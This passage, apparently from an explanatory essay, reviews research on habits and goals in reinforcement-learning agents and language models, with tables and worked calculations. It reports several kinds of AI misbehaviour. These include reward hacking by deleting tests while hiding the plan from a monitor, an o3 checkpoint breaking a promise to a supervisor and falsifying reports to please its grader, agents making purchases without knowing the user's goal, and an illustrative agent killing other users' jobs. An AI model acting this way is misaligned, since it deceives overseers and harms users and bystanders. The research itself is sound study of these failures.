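An agent can store more than a single number and still avoid a step-by-step search. Carvalho and colleagues describe the *successor representation*, which records, for each action, how often the agent expects to visit every later state, with later visits discounted. Written as $M(s,a,\tilde{s})$, where $\tilde{s}$ is a later state, it gives the value of an action through a simple sum:

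$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M(s,a,\tilde{s})\,R(\tilde{s}),$$

where $R(\tilde{s})$ is the reward in each later state. For killing the jobs, the job-killing agent would store a 1 for "memory free", which comes next, and 0.9 for "task finished", which comes a step later. Free memory earns nothing and finishing earns 1, so killing is worth $1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

If the agent learns that finishing now earns 0, the value of killing the jobs becomes $0.9 \times 0 = 0$ without further practice. However, the agent has combined its knowledge of what leads to what into the stored visits and can't easily separate it again. If the computer starts giving every user a fixed share of memory, killing the jobs no longer leads to a finished task, but the stored 0.9 for reaching "task finished" remains until the agent has killed jobs under the new rule and learned from it.

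The table compares the three kinds of control in the three variants of the example. It assumes that the agent recognizes situations by the job list, has learned the new fact, and has not killed any jobs since the change. It also assumes that the planner's model is accurate.

| What has changed | Stored values | Successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user canceled the task | Killing is still worth 0.9, so the agent kills | Killing is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to kill | Killing is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to kill |
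| Killing no longer frees usable memory | Killing is still worth 0.9, so the agent kills | Killing is still worth 0.9, so the agent kills | Killing is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to kill |
| Memory is already free | Killing is at 0.9 and starting at 0, so the agent kills | Killing is at 0.9 and starting at 0, so the agent kills | Killing is worth 0.9 and starting 1, so the agent starts its task |

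An agent with a successor representation passes the devaluation test without planning. Carvalho and colleagues make this point about the classic animal experiments, which changed the food's value but not the route to it. Sensitivity to devaluation rules out control by a stored value, but it does not show that the animal was planning.

They also describe a 2017 experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues that distinguished between the possibilities in people. Participants learned that one starting point led through a middle stage to \$10, and that another led to \$1. They then practiced only the second half of each route, which had changed. For some participants, the two rewards had been swapped. For others, the rewards stayed in place, but each middle stage now led to the other's ending. In both cases the second starting point had become the better choice, but participants had not visited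 either starting point since the change.

Someone relying on stored values would stick with the old choice in both conditions, and a planner would switch in both. Participants adjusted to both changes but did much better when only the rewards had moved, as the successor representation predicts. To test whether people are simply slower to learn about new routes than new rewards, the researchers added a condition in which only rewards changed, but the better reward now lay in a place participants had learned to avoid. An agent using the successor representation would overlook such a place, because the representation covers only where the agent's current policy takes it. Participants did worse here too. The researchers concluded that people combine planning with stored predictions, and *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that they called the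 result a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

Carvalho and colleagues describe an alternative explanation to that mixture, a learner that tracks which predictions tend to vary together. When it learns that a middle stage leads somewhere new, it also revises its predictions for the starting point that used to come before that stage. This lets it partly adjust to a new route without planning ahead.

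### Habits that store no value

All of these accounts explain habits using some estimate of reward or of future states. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that a habit needs neither. In their model, each time the agent takes an action in a given situation, its habit of taking that action there grows stronger, whatever the outcome. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces this idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike. He is famous for the law of effect, which says that rewarded actions recur, but he also proposed a law of exercise, under which people tend to repeat what they have done before regardless of reward.

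In a simplified model, a habit's strength $H$ starts at 0, and each repetition moves it a tenth of the way toward 1. After 30 repetitions, $H$ is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 0.96. The calculation does not include reward, so the result would be the same if none of the 30 actions had been rewarded.

Reward still matters indirectly, because something must first make the agent repeat the action. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues assign this role to a goal-directed system that tracks value, unlike the habit system. The habit system learns from every action, including those the goal-directed system chose, so a sensible choice repeated often enough becomes a habit. For the first 1,000 trials of their simulation, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did. Then the reward rates swapped. The goal-directed system soon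 came to favor B, but the habit system kept strengthening A for as long as the agent kept choosing it, and favored B only long after the swap.

Brain research provides one argument for this view. Habits and goal-directed control depend on separate brain regions. If habits were model-free learning, the signals of model-free and model-based learning should also appear in separate regions, but Miller and colleagues report that these signals largely overlap, mostly in areas that support goal-directed behavior. They suggest that both kinds of learning belong to a single goal-directed system and that habits are separate from it.

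The behavioral evidence is mixed. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of frequency from that of reward and found that the effect of frequency remained. The resulting habits were largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. By contrast, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that more repetition did not make people's responses less sensitive to a change in value, although participants reported that the responses felt more automatic.

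The two views differ on what happens to the job-killing agent if training resumes after finishing has become worthless. If the agent has stored a value, a few unrewarded kills lower that value. If it has stored only a tendency to repeat, each unrewarded kill makes the next one more likely, and the habit fades only when something else leads the agent to act differently.

Language models can acquire tendencies in either way, or in a way that matches neither. Training by imitation produces something close to a habit without values, because it raises the probability of whatever action the recorded example contains, whether or not the action achieved anything, unless developers filter the examples by result. Reward-based training often adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, so reward determines which actions grow more likely, but the model need not store an estimate of it. Some of these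 methods compare each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task. If finishing now earns 0, attempts with and without killing all score 0 and none differs from the average, so more training on the task would neither strengthen nor remove the habit of killing.

### Why the agent never learns to check

An agent that killed jobs only when memory was short would do less damage, so it may seem strange that training doesn't produce one. A short calculation shows how weak the pressure toward checking can be. (The calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the works cited here.)

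Suppose an agent needs some means in a fraction $p$ of its episodes. Where it needs the means, using it brings a benefit $b$. Using it costs $c$ every time, needed or not. Per episode, on average,

- always acting earns $pb - c$;
- acting only when needed earns $p(b - c)$;
- the second exceeds the first by $p(b-c) - (pb - c) = (1-p)\,c$.

The reward for telling the two kinds of episode apart depends only on how often the means is unnecessary and how much using it then lowers the agent's reward. It doesn't depend on $b$, the benefit of the means when the agent needs it.

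The difference is zero if $p = 1$, meaning the means was always necessary in training, or if $c = 0$, meaning that using it doesn't lower the agent's reward. Harm to other people doesn't add to $c$ unless the reward includes it. If half of all kills are unnecessary and each of those destroys five hours of somebody's work, other users lose an average of two and a half hours per episode, but the agent gets the same score as if it had checked first. The job-killing agent meets both conditions, since memory was always short and the lost work belonged to others.

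The agent can learn the means at all if always acting earns more than never acting, which is true whenever $pb$ is greater than $c$. If killing jobs carries no penalty, an agent that needs to do it in only one episode in a hundred still earns more by doing it every time than by never doing it.

Even when the difference is positive, it can be small. With the discount factor in the earlier example, an unnecessary kill delays the reward by one step and so reduces its value from 1 to 0.9, which makes $c$ 0.1. If memory is short in 80% of episodes and the agent always checks correctly, acting only when needed gains $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ per episode. But if the agent overlooks a shortage 5% of the time, it loses $0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.036$ per episode. This is more than it gains, so it would do better to kill the jobs without checking.

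Checking may also take time. Suppose the agent has to use a step to read the memory meter. If memory is short, its reward arrives a step later than if it had killed the jobs at once, and is worth 0.81 instead of 0.9. If memory is free, the agent saves a step by not killing the jobs, but it has already used that step to check, so it earns 0.9. An agent that kills the jobs without checking earns 0.9 in both cases, so checking first never earns more, however rare shortages are. An agent avoids this problem if the memory reading appears on its screen without being requested.

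In a simulation by Karl Friston and colleagues, described by Miller and colleagues, an agent stops checking where its reward is. The agent starts in the center of a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of two arms, and a colored cue at the bottom of the maze shows which. At first it looks at the cue before choosing an arm. But the reward keeps appearing in the same arm, and from about the eighteenth trial the agent goes directly there. It can then replace its planning with a simpler rule, learned by observing its own movements, that links each position to the next. That rule does not change when the reward loses its value, and an agent that relied on it alone would not look at the cue again if the reward moved.

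When two rules earn the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on factors such as which is easier for the network to represent and which the agent tried first. A language model might start reinforcement learning with some inclination to check before it destroys other people's work, because it was already trained on a lot of text about how careful administrators behave. Reward would neither directly remove that inclination nor protect it, and if checking takes even a little time, training will tend to gradually remove it.

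### Model-free training can produce a planner

An agent trained without a model of its environment can still learn to plan if planning earns more reward. "Model-free" describes how developers trained the agent, so the term doesn't establish that the agent acts from stored tendencies. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents the first evidence of such planning from inside a model-free agent.

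Bush and colleagues' agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a neural network that performs three rounds of internal computation before each move, and its developers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses those evaluations to guide what it does.

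They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They were far more accurate than similar probes given only the board. Before the agent had moved, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, these routes matched its later behavior more and more closely, which suggests that it was using the extra time to improve them. In some puzzles it appeared to start with a short route, find it blocked and switch to a longer one.

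The researchers altered these predictions to test whether the network used them, and found that the agent's plans affect what it does. They built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same end, then added signals to the network's activity that marked the short route as one the agent would never take. When the routes were for the agent to walk, it solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they changed, compared with about 30% for random signals of similar size. Changing a box's route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random signals.

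Planning is very useful in Sokoban, since the puzzles vary and mistakes can be permanent. The job-killing agent didn't need to plan during training, because one action worked every time. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

The same agent can act from habit at some times and pursue goals at others. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot in which a single policy network produces both kinds of action. The network produces the behavior that reward trained into it unless it is given a goal as input, in which case it uses the same learned skills to reach that goal without further training. If a language model works similarly, the same weights could produce a habit in response to one prompt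 and a plan in response to another.

Even an agent that plans may not notice when its behavior no longer serves a purpose. The Sokoban agent can work out a new route to a target when the old one is blocked. But it sees only the board, so it cannot tell when filling the targets has stopped being worthwhile.

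## Do trained agents repeat an old action when its purpose is gone?

Trained agents sometimes repeat actions that no longer help them. Researchers have recorded this in video games, text-based household tasks and the written reasoning of language models. To show that such an action is a cached means, researchers have to show that it once helped that agent, that it no longer does, and that the agent's weights sustain it. Even then, the agent may have come to want the action for its own sake.

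### Surplus keys

An early experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* comes close to the free-memory variant of the job-killing example. A small neural network moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. It picked up keys by touching them, and used up one key to open each chest it touched. Only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless and fetching them only delayed the reward.

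The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. (The paper's main text gives no rate.) Occasionally it also tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying, and kept trying until the episode ended.

Keys had been useful to this agent, but the surplus ones were not. The agent had no notes or conversation history, so the tendency must have come from its weights. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing keys as a goal or responding to the sight of them. The researchers describe it as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, perhaps because keys were a more frequent sign of progress than opened chests. That description fits either explanation. When the agent chased the icons, it already had the keys they represented, which looks more like a response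 to anything key-shaped. But an agent that wanted keys and misread the display would do the same.

The paper's better-known result involves CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is a weaker example of a habit outlasting its purpose than the one with keys and chests. Chests can't be opened without keys, but the end of the level was only where the coin happened to be, so the agent may have learned the wrong target from the start.

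However, unlike the key experiment, CoinRun shows that an agent's stored tendency to act can differ from the stored values that helped to train it. The training method produced two components, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the end wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. If it had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The critic helps only during training, and the actor chooses moves without using its estimates. The simple table of values for the job-killing agent doesn't allow for such a difference between tendencies and values.

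A little variety in training greatly reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent may not learn the intended goal even if some training levels distinguish it from a substitute such as "run to the end". Let $\alpha$ be the share of levels in which the two goals call for different behavior, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible average score training may stop, with scores between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy pursues the substitute on every level and still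 counts as trained. For example, if $\alpha = 0.02$, always running to the end lowers the average score by at most 0.02, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best score can't rule it out. The theorem shows that the old behavior may survive, not that it will, and in CoinRun, having the goals differ in 2% of levels was evidently enough for the agent to learn the difference.

### A key with no door

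Language models have also picked up useless keys, though much less consistently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model saw a maze drawn in text, chose one move at a time, and was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them.

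Of the moves that weren't on a shortest route, 75% went toward the key. This doesn't show a strong attraction, because there were few such moves. On average, about 97% of the model's moves were optimal. Some of the others would have gone toward the key by chance, since a random step in an open part of the grid brings an agent closer to a given object about half the time.

A third maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas we would expect about 50% if it had no preference. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without. With about 100 runs of each kind, chance could easily produce this difference.

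The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt doesn't always override this. If so, it may have learned the association from text about keys. The experiment doesn't show that the model was ever rewarded for picking one up, so this isn't evidence that the agent kept repeating an action after it stopped being useful.

A simpler explanation is that the model may have fetched the key because the prompt made it seem important. The model was told that keys unlock doors and how to pick one up, with emphasis on needing the key before it could open a door. Repeating the doorless test without those instructions would help to separate the two explanations. The model ignored the key in 83% of runs, so it usually did take account of the missing door.

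### Acting on a blank task

Liu and colleagues went further and removed the task itself. They took 400 situations from the middle of recorded tasks in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). In each situation, they replaced the task description with "xxxx" and kept everything else, including the record of earlier actions. Five language models each gave ten responses per situation. The instructions explicitly allowed the models to ask the user a question instead of acting.

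All five models often acted anyway. GPT-5.6-Sol, the OpenAI model in the study, did so in 81.3% of responses in the household environment, 36.7% in the science environment and 94.6% in the shop. The researchers then compared "cued" and "unresolved" situations. In a cued situation, the record suggested a next step. For example, when an agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. In an unresolved situation, the model still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure, as when the agent has picked up the phone but hasn't gone anywhere. The table shows how often each model acted, to the nearest percent.

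| Model | Household: cued | Household: unresolved | Science: cued | Science: unresolved | Shop: cued | Shop: unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 29% | 60% | 2% | 100% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 14% | 58% | 14% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98% | 58% | 96% | 88% | 98% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 77% | 97% | 88% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 95% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 88% |

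The models may have been making a reasonable guess rather than acting from habit, where a familiar situation triggers a familiar action whether or not there is a goal. The earlier actions come from runs in which the task was visible, so they are evidence about what the user wanted. A person who took over halfway and saw that someone had carried a phone to a safe would probably open the safe too. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did roughly what a sensible guesser would do, acting when the earlier actions suggested a goal and asking when they didn't. Qwen3-8B acted about as often in both kinds of situation, so its behavior is harder to explain as reasonable guessing.

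Guessing is also harder to justify in the shop, where a purchase is final and asking a question is easy. In one case Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing. It reasoned that it would not have clicked on grey unless the user had requested that color, so it bought the curtain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in the shop, and in 920 of those responses it acknowledged that it lacked the user's requirements. The researchers used another language model as a judge, and it classified all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details.

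Liu and colleagues also tested how good the models' guesses were. They gave the models incomplete or conflicting tasks, let them work to the end, and revealed the full task if a model asked a relevant question. In the household environment, where "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", GPT-5.6-Sol never asked, and its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In the science environment, where the researchers removed details such as which box an object should go into, its success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. The model too rarely asked when it needed to. Of the 62 science episodes that it completed with the full task but failed with the incomplete one, it had not asked for the missing information in 59.

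None of this shows that the models repeat an action after its purpose is gone. A blank task hides the user's goal, but the user may still have one, and the action may still serve it. The study also can't show which actions the models' original training reinforced.

### Old actions under a new task

Liu and colleagues' other main test is closer to the canceled-task variant because it gives the model a new goal that the old action doesn't serve. For example, the next click in a recorded shopping session might select the blue version of a product. The test keeps the page and the history the same but changes the task so that the user wants red. If the model still selects blue, it has repeated the old action. The researchers built 458 such cases and checked that each new task was achievable and that the old action was wrong for it.

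They then fine-tuned seven open-weight models (trained them further) on recorded sessions that included the full task descriptions, and tested them at intervals during this training. The table shows how often four of the models repeated the old action in two of the environments, as a percentage of responses.

| Model | Household: before | Household: step 20 | Household: step 800 | Shop: before | Shop: step 20 | Shop: step 800 |
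|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 | 6.6 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 3.5 | 14.3 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 11.1 | 42.9 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 19.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 | 14.0 | 55.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 22.9 |

The models repeated the old action more often after training in 20 of the 21 combinations of seven models and three environments. The only exception was Qwen3-4B in the shop. Part of this increase could be an artifact, because the researchers counted badly formatted responses as not repeating the action, so learning the format could itself raise the rate. But the rate also rose in the same 20 combinations between step 20, when the models had already had some practice with the format, and step 800.

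The history in each case still points to the old task, and a model might repeat the old action because it takes that history as evidence of what the user wants. But that doesn't explain why the same model repeats the action more often later in training, when the text it receives is identical and only its weights have changed. The result is therefore the best evidence so far that training on an action can make a language model less responsive to the reason for it. It also resembles the overtraining effect in rats.

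Another possible explanation is that narrow training weakened the models' general ability to follow instructions without strengthening any particular response. Each model trained on 6,400 examples drawn from a set of roughly 1,500, so a typical example appeared about four times. If habits were responsible, the actions most common in the recordings should persist most, but a single overall rate can't show whether they did.

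Trained agents also often choose a different action. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together for 2,400 steps, it repeated the old action in 11.4% of responses in the shop. In 77.8%, it chose a next step that the researchers had confirmed would work for the new task. In the household environment, the figures were 7.2% and 13.3%, but the second figure counts only one workable step per case, so it misses other good choices.

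The old actions became more common between step 20 and step 800 in all three environments even when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples that began by restating the task. In one response, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original recording. It was standing at the drawer, and the safe was a short walk away. The restated task and the demonstrated action always agreed in the training examples, so the model could learn to produce both without learning to derive the action from the task.

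The models in these examples learned by imitation, whereas the job-killing agent learned from reward. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning for 200 steps. Repetition of the old action rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in the household tasks, from 0.5% to 2.6% in the science tasks and from 10.0% to 34.8% in the shop, where imitation had slightly reduced the rate for the same model. These results come from one small model, so it is unclear how far they apply to the much larger ones that companies deploy.

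The researchers also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes. As fine-tuning went on, the models gave less attention to the task description and more to the current observation. This fits the idea that they were learning to act on the situation and neglect the goal. On its own it is weak evidence, because later parts of the text can carry information about the task, and a model can use that information without attending to the description directly. (Liu and colleagues also propose a change to the training that lowers the repetition rates.)

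### Reasoning that the answer no longer needs

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) argues that much of this reasoning may be left over from training rather than useful, like an organ that evolution has not removed.

The argument is that reinforcement learning makes everything in a high-scoring attempt more likely, including sentences that had no effect on the answer. Reasoning therefore becomes more common if it tends to accompany good answers, whether or not it produces them. Later the model may learn to find the answer without writing out its reasoning. The reasoning then no longer affects the score, so the reward gives the model no reason to drop it.

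Biddulph's test case is a language model that Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded it for following a simple hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants and rejecting American ones. The model learned the rule but wrote reasoning about things other than nationality. At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation without reasoning first.

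| Condition | Recommendations that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first, as in training | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, original instructions | 73.6% |
| No reasoning, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the fall in accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But the fall is large. If half the applications called for approval, guessing would score 50%, so without its reasoning the model kept between about half and two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Changing the instructions alone recovered nearly 8 points, which supports the format explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for the rest of the fall. As Biddulph also notes, the written text could be carrying information, for instance if the model tends to use certain phrases for Canadian applicants and then relies on them when it answers.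 It is safer to conclude that the reasoning was partly redundant.

Some of this reasoning may also never have had a purpose, and may have accompanied good answers without contributing to them. Arditi and colleagues found that how often the model mentioned a relevant fact depended on whether mentioning it had correlated with correct answers before training. If the rule was to approve people with positive net income, talking about income would naturally lead to the right decision. Reversing the rule meant that talking about income would lead to the wrong decision, and the model did better when it ignored income or got distracted by something else, such as the applicant's degree. Training could then reinforce the distraction, even though its only use had been to avoid a bad argument.

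Biddulph's clearest candidate for reasoning that continued after it stopped being useful comes from an OpenAI experiment on reward hacking. A model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests, and a monitor penalized it for openly planning to do so. The model began writing long, apparently serious attempts at the problem before deleting the tests anyway. Biddulph speculates that such attempts once helped the model solve problems and continued after it had stopped solving them. However, the attempts might have had a new use in hiding the plan from the monitor.

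Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the general idea on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut a model's reasoning short at every possible point and measured how likely the model then was to give its final answer. If the full reasoning has $T$ tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability of that answer after the first $k$ of them, their score is

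$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it has written any reasoning, and this stays at 0.9 throughout. The score is then 0, because cutting the reasoning short makes no difference. If the probability stays near 0.1 until the last few steps and then jumps to 0.9, the score is much higher.

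Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, with rewards that depended only on the answer. The score for how much the model's reasoning mattered fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. The researchers suspected that the model could solve many of these tasks without reasoning, so they trained another copy to answer directly. On the tasks where reasoning had ended up mattering least, this copy did about as well as the one that reasoned, or better.

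A fall in the score is better evidence of a lost purpose than the loan result, because it shows that the reasoning influenced the answer more before training than after. Here the model improved while its circumstances stayed the same, as if the job-killing agent had learned to run its task in 10 gigabytes but still killed jobs. In some tasks, the reasoning also shrank to vague plans or partial restatements of the problem, losing most of the content that had helped produce the answer. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, however, the reasoning reliably became more important. Redundant reasoning is therefore a common but not inevitable result of this training in a small model.

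The main objection to Biddulph's account is that unnecessary reasoning may survive only because training doesn't penalize it. A commenter on the essay suggested that a length penalty would eliminate most useless reasoning, at least on tasks like those in training and with rewards that otherwise depended only on the result. Biddulph agreed that this would probably work, but worried that it would also encourage a model to compress its reasoning into a form people can't read. The objection fits the earlier calculation about checking. Without a length penalty, unnecessary reasoning barely lowers the model's reward, so training does little to remove it.

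### Repetition within a single conversation

A language model can also keep making an old choice because of what is in its prompt, without any habit in its weights. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had three models play a 250-round game. In each round, the model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 coins. Either one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%, or both won half the time, and these odds changed repeatedly without notice. Each prompt contained the full list of earlier choices and results.

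Psychologists use the term perseveration for sticking with a choice that no longer brings rewards. To measure it, the researchers counted how many rounds in a row a player kept choosing the previously better planet after the odds had changed. The table shows the averages when the odds changed in an unpredictable order, alongside earlier data from people.

| Player | Rounds spent on the old choice | Switched after a loss |
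|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.4 | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.9 | 21% |
| Gemini-3 | 10.1 | 21% |
| People | 2.9 | 50% |

Some persistence is sensible in this game, since even the better planet loses one round in five. Suppose, leaving aside the periods when the planets are equal, that a player is 90% sure of having the better one. After one loss, that falls to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%,$$

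so the player should stay. After a second loss it falls to 36%, and the player should switch. Staying for ten rounds is therefore hard to justify, and DeepSeek's average is more extreme still. The odds changed after 16 rounds at most, so some of its runs must have continued through a further change. Yet rigid play didn't always lead to a poor result. Gemini-3 won about 136 rounds on this schedule, almost the same as the human average of 137, so a good overall score can hide slow adaptation.

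The models' weights didn't change during the game, and no model knew beforehand which planet was better, so any preference for one planet must have come from the list of results in the prompt. Training may have made the models too slow to react to losses in general, but the particular choice they repeated was not stored in their weights. Without the list, they would have no record of which planet had been giving rewards, whereas the maze agent would still go after surplus keys at the start of a new game.

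## Is reward hacking a habit or a pursuit of the grader's approval?

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. A coding model might tamper with the tests that check its program so that a broken program passes. If training has rewarded this, the model may keep doing it out of habit, because seeing tests now triggers tampering. Or it may be seeking the approval of its grader, the program or model that assigns the score. Both kinds of model tamper in training, but only the one seeking approval has a reason to stop if it learns that the grader now penalizes tampering.

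### The case for each view

The argument for habit comes from Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Each reward strengthens whatever processing inside the model led to the rewarded action. The model usually doesn't see the reward, and the strengthening works the same way whether or not the model has any concept of reward. So a model that tampered with tests and scored well becomes more likely to tamper again. It would learn to pursue reward itself only if thinking about reward had helped it score, and it can score just as well by reflex, without thinking about reward.

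The opposing argument is that thinking about the grader does help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that tracking the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any scoring rule. A model that trains on thousands of different tasks could learn a separate trick for each, or it could learn to work out what will score well and do that. Working out what the user wants would often earn as much reward. But where that differs from what the grader scores highly, training favors the latter, because the reward comes from the grader.

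Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it for some further end, such as avoiding retraining. It excludes OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, because that agent had no representation of a grader. A model's hacking could also be goal-directed without being reward-seeking, if the model were trying to get the tests to pass without any thought of who would look at the result.

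Some models write about their graders. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to bring out reward-seeking on checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. Two of the checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and their final action targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. In one case, the model deliberately ignored a user who asked for an odd number, because attached data described a grader that rewarded even ones. But written reasoning can persist after it stops affecting what a model does, so a better test of whether the model is pursuing the grader's approval is to change what it believes about the grader and see whether its behavior changes.

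### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Telling the model in its prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognize the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead changed models' beliefs by training them further on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, internal memos and style guides, that described what the grader liked as though it were true. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the models had no behavior to imitate.

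Changing one of a model's beliefs can change others. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must want that style too. Similarly, a model that learns that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

The solution is to teach each copy of the model about two authorities that disagree. One copy learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the alternative, and the other copy learns the reverse. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half about each authority. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

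$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For comparisons across tests, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, since a rate that starts near 100% has little room to rise. (Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, and so does going from 90% to about 98.8%.)

This *contrastive belief update* resembles outcome devaluation because the model has to combine coding skills from one kind of training with knowledge of the grader's preferences from another, without having practiced acting on that knowledge.

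The researchers tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions on all four coding tests. The user-pleasing version favored users on one test and slightly favored the grader on the other three. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader and the new version did so less. Even so, a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is safer evidence than the size of the gap in a single version.

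### Breaking a promise for the grader

In a test of honesty, the model can finish a coding task only by using a restricted editing tool. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it has to either break its promise or fail the task. Of the two copies of the model tested, one had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

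| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under one belief as under the other, while the late checkpoint's were nearly 70 times as high. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

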